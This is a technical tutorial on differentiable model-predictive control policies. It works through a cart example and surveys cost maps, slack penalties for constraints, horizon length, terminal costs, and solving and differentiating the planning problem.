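# Differentiable model-predictive control as a policy: building it, training it, and judging what its constraints guarantee

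## What it means for a policy to plan before each action

Model-predictive control (MPC) controls a machine or an industrial process by planning repeatedly. At every time step, a computer uses a mathematical model to predict how the system would respond to different sequences of commands and picks the sequence that minimizes a cost function. It sends only the first command, measures the result and plans again. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) lists chemical plants, legged robots and agile drones among the successful applications of MPC.

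A differentiable MPC policy is an MPC controller with adjustable numbers in its model or cost function, which training tunes much as it would tune the weights of a neural network. It is called differentiable because one can compute how the chosen command would change if one of those numbers changed slightly, which makes the tuning practical.

The idea combines model-predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning, two fields that developed separately. According to Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and a tractable model exists, and learned controllers where large amounts of training data are easy to generate. They find the two approaches' strengths nearly complementary, which is why so many researchers have tried to combine them.

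### The basic terms, and a small example

A controller works in discrete steps. The state is the set of numbers that describes the system at one step, such as a position and a velocity. The action is what the controller sets, such as a force, a steering angle, or a valve opening. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A policy is any rule that turns the information the controller has into an action. Often the controller receives only observations, such as a camera image, and must estimate the state from them.

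A cost assigns a number to each state and action, with higher numbers for worse ones. Reinforcement learning usually uses reward, which is cost with the sign flipped. The horizon is the number of future steps the controller plans over. A constraint is a condition the plan must meet, no matter how much breaking it would lower the cost.

All of these fit into one small problem, which will serve as the running example. A cart stands some distance from a mark, and the controller must close the gap e. The gap is the state. The action u is a push, and the next gap is e − b·u, where b measures how far one unit of push moves the cart. The cost is

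q·(e − b·u)²/2 + r·u²/2

where q weighs the gap that remains and r weighs the effort. The motor is limited, so the action must lie between −1 and 1. Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to u to zero gives

u = q·b·e / (q·b² + r)

and where this falls outside the limits, the controller cuts it off at the nearest one. Cutting off is the exact answer here because the cost is a parabola in u that opens upwards, so the best permitted point is the one closest to the bottom.

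With b = q = r = 1 and a gap of 1.5, the action is 0.75 and the cost is 0.5625. An action at the limit of 1 would close more of the gap but raise the cost to 0.625, and taking no action would raise it to 1.125. With a gap of 3, the formula gives an action of 1.5, which the limit reduces to 1, leaving a gap of 2.

### Planning over a horizon, then planning again

The controller above looks one step ahead. If it instead minimizes the total cost over two steps, with the same numbers, the best plan from a gap of 1.5 is to push 0.9 now and 0.3 at the next step, which reduces the gap to 0.6 and then to 0.3. The first push is larger than the one-step controller's 0.75 because closing the gap early now reduces cost at two steps instead of one. A three-step horizon raises the first push to about 0.923, and an infinite horizon raises it to about 0.927. Two steps therefore capture most of the benefit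 of looking ahead in this example, though systems with more inertia can need a much longer horizon.

An MPC controller applies the first push, 0.9, and discards the rest of the plan. At the next step it measures a gap of 0.6 and plans two steps from there. The new plan starts with a push of 0.36 instead of the old plan's 0.3. If somebody has bumped the cart and the gap is really 1.0, the new plan starts with a push of 0.6, while the old plan would still have used 0.3. Replanning lets MPC respond to events that its model leaves out. Each new measurement corrects the plan's starting point, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

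MPC does not generally produce the best possible policy. *Reinforcement Learning over Model Predictive Control*, a set of tutorial slides by Reinhardt (2026), describes how MPC simplifies the problem one would like to solve. That problem has an infinite horizon and random outcomes, and its solution is a rule for responding to whatever happens. MPC cuts the future off at a finite horizon and adds a terminal cost, an estimate of everything that comes after. In its common form, it predicts a single next state instead of a range of possible ones. It also searches for a fixed list of actions rather than a rule that reacts to events. Reinhardt sees no reason for the resulting policy to match the optimal one, and he calls MPC a heuristic that finds good enough solutions with little computation.

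Learning can help by adjusting the cost to make up for a short horizon. In the cart problem, raising q from 1 to 1.618 makes the one-step controller push exactly as hard as the infinite-horizon controller, provided the gap is small enough that the motor limit has no effect. The larger q no longer accurately measures how much a remaining gap matters at one step, but it accounts for the later costs that the one-step controller leaves out, so it yields a better policy with only a one-step calculation. Reiter and colleagues make the general point for terminal costs that a close estimate of the cost to come allows a shorter horizon, which reduces the computation needed to solve the problem.

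### MPC as a policy class

Written out in general, the problem that the controller solves at each step is to choose states x₁, …, x_T and actions u₁, …, u_T so as to

minimise C₁(x₁, u₁) + … + C_T(x_T, u_T)

subject to x₁ = x and x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

together with any limits on states and actions. Here x is the current state, C the cost, f the dynamics and T the horizon. The solution is the plan. A state goes in and the first action of the plan comes out, so the whole procedure is a policy:

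u = π(x; C, f)

The state, written before the semicolon, changes at every step of operation. The cost and dynamics, written after it, are parameters that training changes. A policy class is the set of all policies that can be obtained by varying the parameters. For the cart with a one-step horizon, the class consists of all rules of the form "push q·b·e/(q·b² + r), within the limits". If q, r and b are positive, the policy never pushes the cart away from the mark.

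Training a policy that plans involves two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is the planning problem, which the policy solves at every control step. The outer problem is to find the parameters of the inner problem that give the lowest loss or the highest return. The two objectives can differ. In racing, for example, the outer objective may score lap time and crashes, while the inner cost contains only quadratic penalties on position and speed.

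The parameters can be constants, with the same q and r used every time. They can also depend on what the controller observes, in which case a neural network called a cost map supplies them. For example, the cart might carry a camera and skid on wet floors when pushed hard. The cost map receives the image and returns r = 1 for a dry floor and r = 3 for a wet one. At a gap of 1.5, the cart then pushes 0.75 on the dry floor and 0.375 on the wet one. Training, rather than a hand-written rule, has shaped the network so that the planner pushes gently on wet floors. Reiter and colleagues call this arrangement hierarchical and note that the network runs before the planner starts, so a more complex network doesn't make the inner problem harder to solve. Putting a network inside the inner problem, for instance as its dynamics model, loses this advantage.

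The racing drone of Romero and colleagues follows the same steps at full scale. Its observation has 36 numbers, which give the drone's velocity and orientation and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates. The cost map, a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, takes these numbers and outputs one quadratic and one linear cost coefficient per state and input variable for every step of the horizon. A final squashing function keeps each coefficient between 0.1 and 100,000, so that the inner problem always has a proper minimum. The planner uses this cost, the drone's current state and a physical model of its flight to produce a plan within the rotors' thrust limits. The drone then receives the thrust and rotation rates from the start of that plan.

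A generic network policy has no planning step. A neural network maps the 36 numbers directly to thrust and rotation rates. Romero and colleagues use such a policy as their baseline. It starts from random weights, so anything it encodes about gravity, inertia or the purpose of a gate comes from training. But it can represent almost any mapping, including ones that no quadratic cost over a short horizon could produce.

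A neural network policy also takes much less computation to run than one that plans before each action. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisation solve behind every action as one of the two main obstacles to training MPC policies. Time limits also matter in operation. According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers can usually put a tight bound on how long a network takes to compute its output, whereas a solver for a nonlinear planning problem often has no such bound and may fail to return a usable plan.

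### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to act like an expert, which can be a human pilot or a slow but excellent controller. The data are pairs of situations and the actions the expert took in them, so the task is ordinary supervised learning. If an expert faced with a gap of 1.5 pushes 1.0 and the cart's policy pushes 0.75, the error is 0.25, and raising q from 1 to 2 removes it. The method doesn't require specifying what the expert was trying to achieve. However, the policy learns little about situations the expert never entered, and the loss doesn't reward it for doing better than the expert.

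Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and collects a reward at each step, and training makes actions that led to high total reward more likely. Romero and colleagues give their drone 10 points for passing a gate and subtract 10 for a collision. Otherwise, they reward progress towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for spinning. A planner that needs smooth costs could not use this reward directly, because the reward jumps at a collision, but such a reward works well for training the policy. Policies without a built-in model often need millions of simulated interactions, and they learn that some actions are bad by trying them.

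*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) points out that most leading algorithms for either method require only that the policy be differentiable. A differentiable planner can therefore replace a network in existing training code.

### Where the idea came from

In the same paper, Tamar and colleagues put a planner inside a neural network. Reactive networks, which map an observation to an action without planning, had learned to navigate a set of grid maps with obstacles but did poorly on new maps. Tamar and colleagues conceded that a reactive network could in principle learn the right action for every map, but they thought this would take an impractical amount of data. They instead expressed value iteration, a classic planning algorithm that spreads the value of the goal outwards from cell to cell, as a stack of convolution and maximum operations. Standard training could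 then adjust the map of rewards on which the network planned. Their networks generalised better to unseen maps than reactive ones.

Value iteration suits grids, but a vehicle with a continuous position and velocity needs a four-dimensional grid even on a flat floor, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Path Integral Networks* (Okada, Aoshima and Rigazio, 2017) therefore uses a planner for continuous actions. Path integral control starts from a guessed sequence of actions, simulates many randomly disturbed copies of it, and averages the disturbances, giving the most weight to those that led to low cost. Repeating this improves the sequence. Every operation is differentiable, so both the dynamics and the cost can be trained by backpropagating through all the repetitions, a technique called unrolling. This worked on a linear system and a simulated pendulum,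 but it required storing every intermediate value from up to about 200 repetitions, and the experiments took more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Other groups unrolled other planners in the same years, including one that performs gradient descent on the actions.

A different line of work made optimisation a component of neural networks. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built a network layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and showed how to differentiate that solution exactly. Their layer learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku from examples alone, which suggested that such layers can learn hard constraints that ordinary layers have difficulty learning. A planning problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost is also a quadratic program, but a general-purpose solver does not scale well to problems as large as those in planning.

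Brandon Amos and co-authors combined these two lines of research in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018). They treated MPC as a policy class, u = π(x; C, f), in which both the cost C and the dynamics f can be learned, and they computed gradients from the finished plan without unrolling the solver. They tested it with imitation learning on a pendulum and a cart-pole. Romero and colleagues later used the same construction in reinforcement learning and on real drones.

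### Three claims about such policies

Advocates claim that differentiable MPC policies have three advantages over generic network policies: they need fewer samples, their constraints hold, and people can predict what they will do.

The cart shows why a planning policy can need fewer samples. If b is known, a single expert push that stays inside the limits determines the ratio of r to q, and with it the policy's action at every other gap. The same push would leave the actions of a network with thousands of weights largely undetermined at other gaps. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* reports a large reduction in samples, on tasks it describes as simple. The argument assumes that some choice of q and r reproduces the expert. If the expert follows a rule outside the class, more data will not make the planner match the expert, and a network may eventually do better.

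Romero and colleagues write that placing the planner last ensures commands that respect the system's limits. Their planner enforces limits on the inputs but not on the states. The controller sets the cart's action itself, so the action bound holds whatever q and r training produces. A generic network can also meet this bound by clipping its output, but the clipped action does not come from a plan that accounts for the limit. A rule that the cart must never roll past the mark is a state constraint, which the planner can enforce only on the gap it predicts. If the true b is larger than the one in the model, a cart following a plan that stops at the mark will overshoot it.

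The claim about foreseeable behaviour depends on an engineer being able to inspect the cost and the dynamics separately and look at the plan before the cart moves. How useful this is depends on what training was free to change. Reiter and colleagues warn that when learning reshapes a planner purely for performance, explainability and safety suffer, particularly if the model or the constraints may change. The cart's q of 1.618 is already a mild example of a number that no longer means what its name suggests. A cost map adds another difficulty because it is itself a generic network. Given an image of a floor unlike any in its training data, it may return any r within its permitted range, and the planner will then compute the best push for the wrong cost.

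## Setting up the problem: what to fix, what to learn, what to bound

The cart's inner problem contains three numbers that training could change: the weight q on the remaining gap, the weight r on effort, and b, the distance that one unit of push moves the cart. Before training, the designer has to decide which of these to learn, what range each may take, and which limits the plan must respect. These decisions interact. For example, giving training too much freedom to change the cost can unintentionally weaken a constraint.

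### Cost, dynamics or both

With a one-step horizon, and away from the motor limit, the cart pushes b/(b² + r/q) units for every unit of gap. If b is known, an expert's pushes determine the ratio r/q, but not q and r separately. If b is also unknown, they don't determine even the ratio. For example, a model with b = 1 and a ratio of 1 pushes half a unit per unit of gap, and so does a model with b = 0.5 or b = 1.5 and a ratio of 0.75.

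The three policies behave identically until someone adds a limit on the gap. From a gap of 1.5 they all push 0.75, but they predict different remaining gaps: 0.75 for b = 1, 1.125 for b = 0.5 and 0.375 for b = 1.5. Requiring the remaining gap to be at most 1 would make the policy with b = 0.5 push at the motor's limit and leave the other two unchanged. State constraints act on predictions, so enforcing them correctly requires the right b, which can't be learned from the expert's pushes.

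This is a good reason to fix the dynamics when a decent physical model exists and to learn only the cost. Romero and colleagues do so for their drone and Zhang and colleagues for a racing car. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) do so for simulated city driving in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*. They replace the last layer of a trained driving network with a planner and train the result to copy the original network. In all three cases the physics was known well enough, and the hard part was expressing good driving or flying as a smooth cost.

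Learning the dynamics makes sense when the physical constants are unknown. The experiments in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* keep the equations of motion and learn only their constants: mass, length and gravity for the pendulum, and two masses, a length and gravity for the cart-pole. One can fit such constants to observed state transitions, which is system identification, or tune them to lower the policy's training loss. The two methods can give different results when the equations are wrong. In one experiment, the expert's pendulum had damping and a wind force that the learner's equations lacked. System identification predicted the next state slightly better, but tuning on the imitation loss imitated the expert better.

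That result favours the task loss only if nothing else depends on the predictions. A value of b that compensates for a missing wind term may produce good pushes but poor forecasts, and a state constraint would then act on those forecasts. Zhang and colleagues leave joint learning of cost and dynamics to future work because they don't know how to balance planning performance against the model's physical fidelity. A cautious approach is to identify the dynamics from transitions, freeze them, and then learn the cost.

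### Constants or a cost map

The choice between constants and a cost map makes little difference to the software. *MPCRL with leap-c* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes a library in which the designer registers named parameters, such as a target state and a mass, and marks them as differentiable. Either constants or a cost map can then supply their values.

Constants suit a task where the same trade-off is right throughout. People can read them, and they are few enough to tune with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries parameter values and needs no gradients. A cost map suits a task whose aim changes along the way. When the racing drone passes a gate, the next gate becomes the target, and the cost map changes the coefficients accordingly. Romero and colleagues describe this as a kind of mode switching that is hard to achieve with conventional MPC.

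The drawback of a cost map is its size. Zhang and colleagues' map uses 81,681 network weights to produce 17 cost weights. They consider that too many network weights for Bayesian optimisation, so gradients through the planner are necessary.

A designer who already has a hand-tuned controller can have the network output corrections to the controller's cost weights instead of the weights themselves. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) does this for racing cars, so training starts from a cost function that already works reasonably well.

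### Keeping the inner problem well posed

A network's raw outputs can take any value, including values that ruin the planning problem. Suppose training sets r to −2 in the cart problem, with q = b = 1. The cost becomes a parabola that opens downwards, so its lowest permitted point is at one of the motor limits. The cart then pushes at full strength whatever the gap, even exactly at the mark, where both directions are equally good. Small changes in q or r no longer change the push, so training gets no gradient from it.

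The control weights need a lower bound above zero, while the state weights can fall to zero. With q = 0 and r = 0.1, the cart's only best push is zero, but with both weights at zero, every push gives the same objective value and no single push is best. More generally, if the dynamics are linear and some plan meets the constraints, non-negative state weights and strictly positive control weights guarantee a single best plan.

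The usual way to enforce such a range is a sigmoid, a function σ that squashes any number into the interval between 0 and 1. One then sets the weight to

low + (high − low)·σ(z)

where z is the network's raw output. For a version of their planner without state constraints, Hartmann and Naghizadeh let state weights range from 0 to 10 and control weights from 0.1 to 10. Romero and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 100,000 works the same way.

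The form of the cost also determines how many numbers the network has to produce. Romero and colleagues use a diagonal matrix Q of quadratic weights and a vector p of linear coefficients, so their cost map has 2T(n_state + n_input) outputs for a horizon of T steps. With ten state variables, four inputs and a horizon of two steps, that is 56 outputs. A full symmetric Q would raise this to 238, because it also has an entry for every pair of variables. A diagonal Q can't directly penalise a combination, such as being fast and off-centre at once, but a cost map can partly compensate by raising the weight on speed whenever its input shows that the drone is off-centre.

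The linear and quadratic coefficients together set the targets. For one variable, the cost Q·x² + p·x is lowest at x = −p/(2Q), so with Q = 1 and p = −4 the target is 2. If training lowers Q to 0.1 and leaves p unchanged, the variable gets less weight, but its target also moves to 20. Romero and colleagues give p the same positive range as Q, which would, taken literally, allow only targets below zero. A general-purpose cost map needs linear coefficients of both signs.

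In the version Zhang and colleagues deployed on a real car, the network outputs a bounded offset δ from the reference and the program computes p = −2Qδ, so changing Q no longer moves the target. The outputs are also easier to interpret. The trained network set the target speed about 2 m/s above the reference on average and put roughly 100 times the hand-tuned weight on yaw rate and sideslip.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh's main design fixes the sum of the weights as well as their signs. Their planner has six weights at each step of the horizon, one each for lateral position, heading, speed, steering angle, acceleration and steering rate. A softmax produces the six weights, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Each of the two control weights has a floor of 0.01. Longitudinal position gets no weight because the speed target already sets the car's progress, and a position target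 could conflict with it.

A fixed sum at every step would make all steps of the plan equally important. The network therefore also outputs a node weight for each step, where a node is a predicted time step. It equals

κ = 1 + 0.75·tanh(z − z̄)

where z̄ is the average raw output over the horizon and tanh squashes its argument into the range from −1 to 1. The node weight thus lies between 0.25 and 1.75, and it equals 1 everywhere if the raw outputs are equal. It multiplies everything in the cost of that step, including the penalty for broken constraints.

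### Hard limits and slack

Action bounds are the easy case. Some permitted action always exists, so a hard bound can never leave the planner without a solution.

A hard state constraint can leave the solver with no valid plan to return. Suppose the next gap must be at most 1 and the cart starts from a gap of 3. Even a full push leaves a gap of 2, so no plan satisfies the constraint. This happens easily during training, because an untrained policy often reaches such states. Some state constraints don't cause this problem because the controller can always obey them. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives the example of a limit on how fast an input may change, which engineers often rewrite as a state constraint.

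For the rest, the standard remedy is to add a slack variable s, which is zero or positive. The rule becomes "the next gap must be at most 1 + s", and the cost function includes a penalty on s. From a gap of 3, the solver now returns a full push with s = 1.

Many useful limits must also be expressed as simple shapes before a solver can handle them. The drivable area of a curved road has no simple formula, so Hartmann and Naghizadeh keep each predicted position between two straight lines, one for each edge of the road. They recompute these lines from the observation at every control step, leaving room for the car's body and a margin of 0.2 m. Where the road is too narrow for the car, they drop the line constraint. The plan must also stay outside an ellipse around each of the four nearest vehicles, which they move forward at that vehicle's current velocity. All of these constraints have slack.

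Even a hard constraint applies only at the discrete steps of the plan. The continuous motion can violate it between those steps, as *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) points out.

### How much slack should cost

Ideally, slack changes nothing when some plan can meet the constraint. Whether this holds depends on the penalty's form and size.

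Take the cart at a gap of 1.5, with b = q = r = 1, and require the remaining gap g to be at most 0.6. As a function of g, the cost is

J(g) = g²/2 + (1.5 − g)²/2

Without the constraint, the best g is 0.75. With it, the cart pushes 0.9 and g is 0.6. The slope of J at that point is −0.3, so relaxing the constraint by a small amount would reduce J by 0.3 times that amount. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

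We now add slack s with a linear penalty ρ·s. Each unit of violation lowers the original objective by at most 0.3 and adds ρ in penalty. If ρ is above 0.3, the solution is the same as with a hard constraint. If ρ is 0.2, the best g is 0.65 and the plan breaks the limit by 0.05, even though a plan that respects it exists. The exact penalty condition is that ρ must exceed the constraint's multiplier, which is 0.3 here. Hartmann and Naghizadeh take this condition from *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

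When several constraints each have their own slack variable and share the same penalty weight, that weight must exceed the largest multiplier. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) instead uses one slack variable for all the constraints at a time step, so only the largest violation at that step is penalized. This makes the problem smaller, but the weight must then exceed the sum of the multipliers, because one unit of slack relaxes all the constraints at once.

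A quadratic penalty, γ·s²/2, can't be exact because its slope at s = 0 is zero, so a very small violation adds almost nothing to the objective. In the cart example, γ = 10 leaves a gap of 0.625 and γ = 100 leaves about 0.603. Its advantage is that it is smooth. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) prefers a smooth penalty to a linear one for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues use a quadratic penalty to keep their planner solvable while the policy changes. Adding a large enough linear term to the quadratic one makes the penalty exact.

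Setting the penalty high enough to force the condition to hold can do harm. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear penalty term does so, and *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) finds that large quadratic penalties can weaken the stability properties of existing soft-constrained designs.

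### Why learned weights can break the condition

The multiplier depends on the cost weights. If training multiplies the cart's q and r by 10, the cart behaves exactly as before wherever the limit doesn't affect the plan, but the multiplier rises from 0.3 to 3. A slack penalty weight of 1, which used to be ample, is now too low, and the best plan leaves a gap of 0.7 instead of 0.6. The constraint has become soft even though neither the limit nor the slack penalty weight changed. An imitation loss can encourage this, because a softer constraint lets the policy follow the expert more closely wherever the expert crosses the limit.

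Hartmann and Naghizadeh ran into this problem. In their first constrained version, each slack variable had a fixed penalty of 100, and the cost weights came from sigmoids. The cost weights grew to a total of about 825 per step, which outweighed the slack penalty and slowed the solver.

They then compared several designs on 250 validation scenes. Their measure, the failure rate, is the sum of the collision and off-road rates, and lower is better:

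| Design | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No state constraints | 0.045 |
| Road limits added only after training | 0.135 |
| Road and vehicle limits added only after training | 0.307 |
| Trained with limits, sigmoid weights | 0.110 |
| Trained with limits, sigmoid weights with a cap | 0.326 |
| Trained with limits, fixed-sum weights | 0.158 |
| Trained with limits, fixed-sum weights and node weights | 0.050 |

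Capping the weights failed because the network could still shrink all of them together. Fixing their sum and setting the slack penalty to match keeps the ratio of weights to penalty from drifting in either direction. This change alone did worse than the plain sigmoids, because the policy couldn't follow the original network's path where it crossed a limit. Adding the node weights fixed this. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 0.158 to 0.050 is large. The comparison also shows that a designer can't simply add constraints to a finished policy.

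Fixing the sum of the weights does not prove that the penalty is exact, because the bound on the multipliers also depends on the dynamics. Hartmann and Naghizadeh claim only that the slack penalty coefficient stays above the multipliers in practice, and a stronger claim would fail for the cart. Let q = r = 0.5, so that the weights add up to 1, and let the slack penalty coefficient also be 1. If the motor is weak, with b = 0.1, and the cart must get from a gap of 0.68 to 0.6, it needs a push of 0.8 and the multiplier is 3.7, which exceeds the coefficient.

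Logging the slack during training is worthwhile, but positive slack can mean either that no plan could meet the limit or that the penalty on slack was too low. Re-solving the problem with a hard constraint shows which.

### Horizon length

Romero and colleagues measured how much computation a longer horizon costs for their drone:

| Policy | Training time | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 21 min | 0.5 ms |
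| Planner, 2 steps | 11 h 30 min | 13.5 ms |
| Planner, 5 steps | 22 h 6 min | 37.5 ms |
| Planner, 10 steps | 39 h 36 min | 69.9 ms |

The drone needed a new command every 20 ms, so only the two-step planner was fast enough. These times come from a Python implementation, and Romero and colleagues expect optimised code to be much faster. Optimising the code would probably change the ratios between the times for different horizons less than the times themselves.

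But a violation can lie beyond a short horizon until it is too late to avoid. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If its planner covers one second, it can predict at most about 20 m of road, so an obstacle 30 m away places no limit on the plan. By the time the obstacle is within range, no plan can avoid it. The inner problem had a solution at one step and has none a little later, so it lacks recursive feasibility. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's planner has this horizon and braking limit, and relies on the learned speed targets to slow the car early enough.

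The classical answer is a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end in a state where a known controller can respect all limits from then on. For the car, the plan might have to end at a speed low enough for the car to stop within the clear distance. Such constraints are often hard to design, and many learned planners leave them out.

### Terminal costs

The cart's weight of 1.618, which let a one-step planner match an infinite horizon, includes a terminal cost. Of that weight, 1 is for the next gap itself and 0.618 is for all the costs that follow from it. The second part gives the value function, the lowest total cost obtainable from a given state onwards, which is 0.618·e²/2 for a gap e.

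That formula ignores the motor limit. For a gap of 3, it gives a cost of 2.78, but the cart can close only one unit per step, so the true cost is 3.81. Constraints make the value function steeper than a parabola far from the target, which is one reason to learn it from data.

There are two ways to bring a learned value function into the planner. The explicit way is to train a network to estimate it and use that network, or a quadratic approximation of it, as the terminal cost. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions (2024)* points out that the classical MPC objective does not include the constraints, and therefore adds slack penalties to the value function that the network learns. States that lead to a violation then have a high cost, so a short-horizon planner can steer away from them.

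The implicit way is to learn the weights of the last step during training. Romero and colleagues tested whether the last-step cost their policy had learned reflected long-term value. Their reinforcement learning method also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. After training a drone to hover, they collected 524,288 samples and fitted a single linear layer to predict the last-step cost coefficients from the critic's first and second derivatives. The predictions were accurate, while the same procedure on random data failed, so the last-step cost carries information about long-term value. But hovering with a quadratic reward is the case in which theory predicts a nearly quadratic value function. A strong correlation also doesn't make the learned cost a correct terminal cost.

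### Training a short planner to match a long one

ZipMPC handles the horizon differently, by training a short-horizon planner to reproduce the plans of a long-horizon planner that drives well but runs too slowly. A network takes the car's state and the track's curvature over the whole long horizon, and outputs corrections to the short planner's cost weights. Both planners start from the same state, and the loss is the squared difference between their predicted states and actions over the first few steps. Gradients flow back through the short planner into the network. Tamar and co-workers trained a cost for the same purpose in 2017, but they got their gradients by unrolling the solver.

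Rickenbach and colleagues compared four ways to approximate a 25-step planner on 1,000 starting states. The figures are the errors over the first five steps:

| Method | 5-step planner | 10-step planner |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned cost | 0.203 | 0.088 |
| Constant correction, from Bayesian optimisation | 0.150 | 0.086 |
| Network that copies the long planner directly | 0.086 | 0.108 |
| ZipMPC | 0.068 | 0.043 |

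At ten steps, a constant correction barely reduced the error, while a correction that depends on state and curvature halved it. This is good evidence for using a cost map rather than constants, although the two methods also used different optimisers. The direct network, which had no planner inside, did worse than the hand-tuned short planner at ten steps. On the track, ZipMPC came close to the long planner's lap times.

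The long-horizon planner supplies the targets, so its flaws carry over to the short-horizon planner that drives the car, and the method must start with a good hand-tuned cost for the long-horizon planner. Rickenbach and colleagues also leave out terminal costs and constraints, partly because research shows that long-horizon planners can do without them. That argument doesn't necessarily apply to the short-horizon planner.

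### Choices and consequences

| Decision | Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to learn | Cost only | Predictions keep their physical meaning | Needs a good model from the start |
| | Dynamics only | Can recover unknown physical constants | Tuning on the task loss can make forecasts worse |
| | Both | Fits the widest range of behaviour | Different models give the same actions but different predictions |
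| Form of the parameters | Constants | Few and readable | One trade-off for every situation |
| | Cost map | Adapts to what the controller observes | Thousands of network weights; unreliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Cost weights | Separate sigmoid ranges | Simple; each weight stays in its range | The total can outgrow the slack price |
| | Fixed sum with node weights | Keeps the ratio of weights to slack price steady | Exactness still depends on the dynamics |
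| Action limits | Hard bounds | A permitted action always exists | None for solvability |
| State limits | Hard constraints | Every plan meets them at its time steps | Sometimes no plan exists |
| | Linear slack | Same plan as a hard constraint if the price is high enough | Learned weights can make the price too low |
| | Quadratic slack | Smooth | Gives way slightly whenever the limit matters |
| Horizon | Long | More of the future in the plan | Slow to train and run |
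| | Short, with a learned terminal cost | Fast | Depends on the accuracy of the value estimate |
| | Short, trained to match a long planner | Fast, with plentiful training data | Inherits the long planner's flaws |

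## Solving the planning problem and differentiating through it

In a differentiable MPC policy, the forward pass solves the inner problem and returns the plan. The backward pass converts the gradient of a training loss with respect to that plan into a gradient with respect to the parameters. Training needs both passes, but a deployed policy needs only the forward pass.

### The forward pass

The simplest planning problem, called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no limits. The Riccati recursion solves it exactly by working backwards from the end of the horizon.

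In the cart's two-step problem with b = q = r = 1, the best last push is half of the remaining gap e, which leaves a cost of 0.5·e²/2. The first step is therefore a one-step problem with a weight of 1.5 on the gap instead of 1, and the best push is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 of the gap. Working forwards from a gap of 1.5 gives pushes of 0.9 and 0.3, the same plan as before. Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) state in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that the computation grows in proportion to the horizon and with the cube of the number of state and action variables.

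Most machines have nonlinear dynamics, so the solver approximates the planning problem. It starts from a guessed plan, replaces the dynamics with a linear model and the cost with a quadratic one around that plan, solves the easier problem, and repeats around the new plan. The basic form of this method is iterative LQR, or iLQR.

Suppose the cart's wheels slip more the harder it pushes, so that a push of u moves it by u − u²/4. Near an initial guess of zero, the wheels barely slip, and the linear model gives a push of 0.75. Near 0.75, an extra unit of push moves the cart by only 0.625, and the solution drops to 0.611. The next rounds give 0.659, 0.644 and 0.649, and the push settles at 0.647. This is a fixed point because approximating the problem around this plan and solving it returns the same plan.

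Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) works the same way but also linearises the constraints, so it can handle limits on states as well as actions. Each round produces a quadratic program. Since a full step to its solution can overshoot, most SQP solvers add a line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps one that improves a combined measure of cost and constraint violation.

The quadratic programs need a solver that can handle limits. An interior-point method adds a barrier term to the objective that rises steeply near each limit, and shrinks the barrier as it converges. It typically takes few iterations, but each one requires factorising a new matrix, which is the slowest part of solving a linear system.

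The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) instead takes many iterations that each need little compute. It keeps two copies of the plan, one that may exceed the limits and one clipped to them, and adjusts a correction term until the copies match. For the cart at a gap of 3, where the best permitted push is 1, the unclipped copy is 1.148 after four iterations and 1.013 after ten (with a step-size parameter of 1, starting from zero). The matrix is the same in every iteration, so the solver factorises it once and reuses the result.

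An ADMM solver that stops early can return a plan that slightly violates its constraints. Clipping the action before applying it restores an action bound, but a violated state constraint has no equivalent fix, because changing a predicted state means changing the actions that lead to it.

### The backward pass

A solver could estimate gradients by changing each parameter slightly and solving again, but this needs at least one extra solve per parameter. Implicit differentiation uses the conditions that any solution must satisfy, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For the one-step cart with b = r = 1 and a positive gap, only the upper motor limit matters, and the conditions are

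−q·(e − u) + u + μ = 0

u ≤ 1, μ ≥ 0 and μ·(u − 1) = 0

where μ is the multiplier of the limit. The first line requires the slope of the cost to be zero unless the limit is pushing back. The last condition allows the limit to push back only when the action is at it. At a gap of 1.5 and q = 1, the solution is u = 0.75 and μ = 0. At q = 3, it is u = 1 and μ = 0.5.

For a general problem, let w contain the plan and all the multipliers, let θ be the parameters, and write the conditions that hold with equality as F(w, θ) = 0. When θ changes slightly, w must change in such a way that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into a formula for the change:

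dw/dθ = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

For the cart below its motor limit, F is −q·(e − u) + u. Its derivative with respect to u is 1 + q, and its derivative with respect to q is −(e − u). Therefore

du/dq = (e − u)/(1 + q) = e/(1 + q)²

which is 0.375 at q = 1 and e = 1.5. Raising q to 1.1 should raise the push by about 0.0375, and the true increase is 0.0357.

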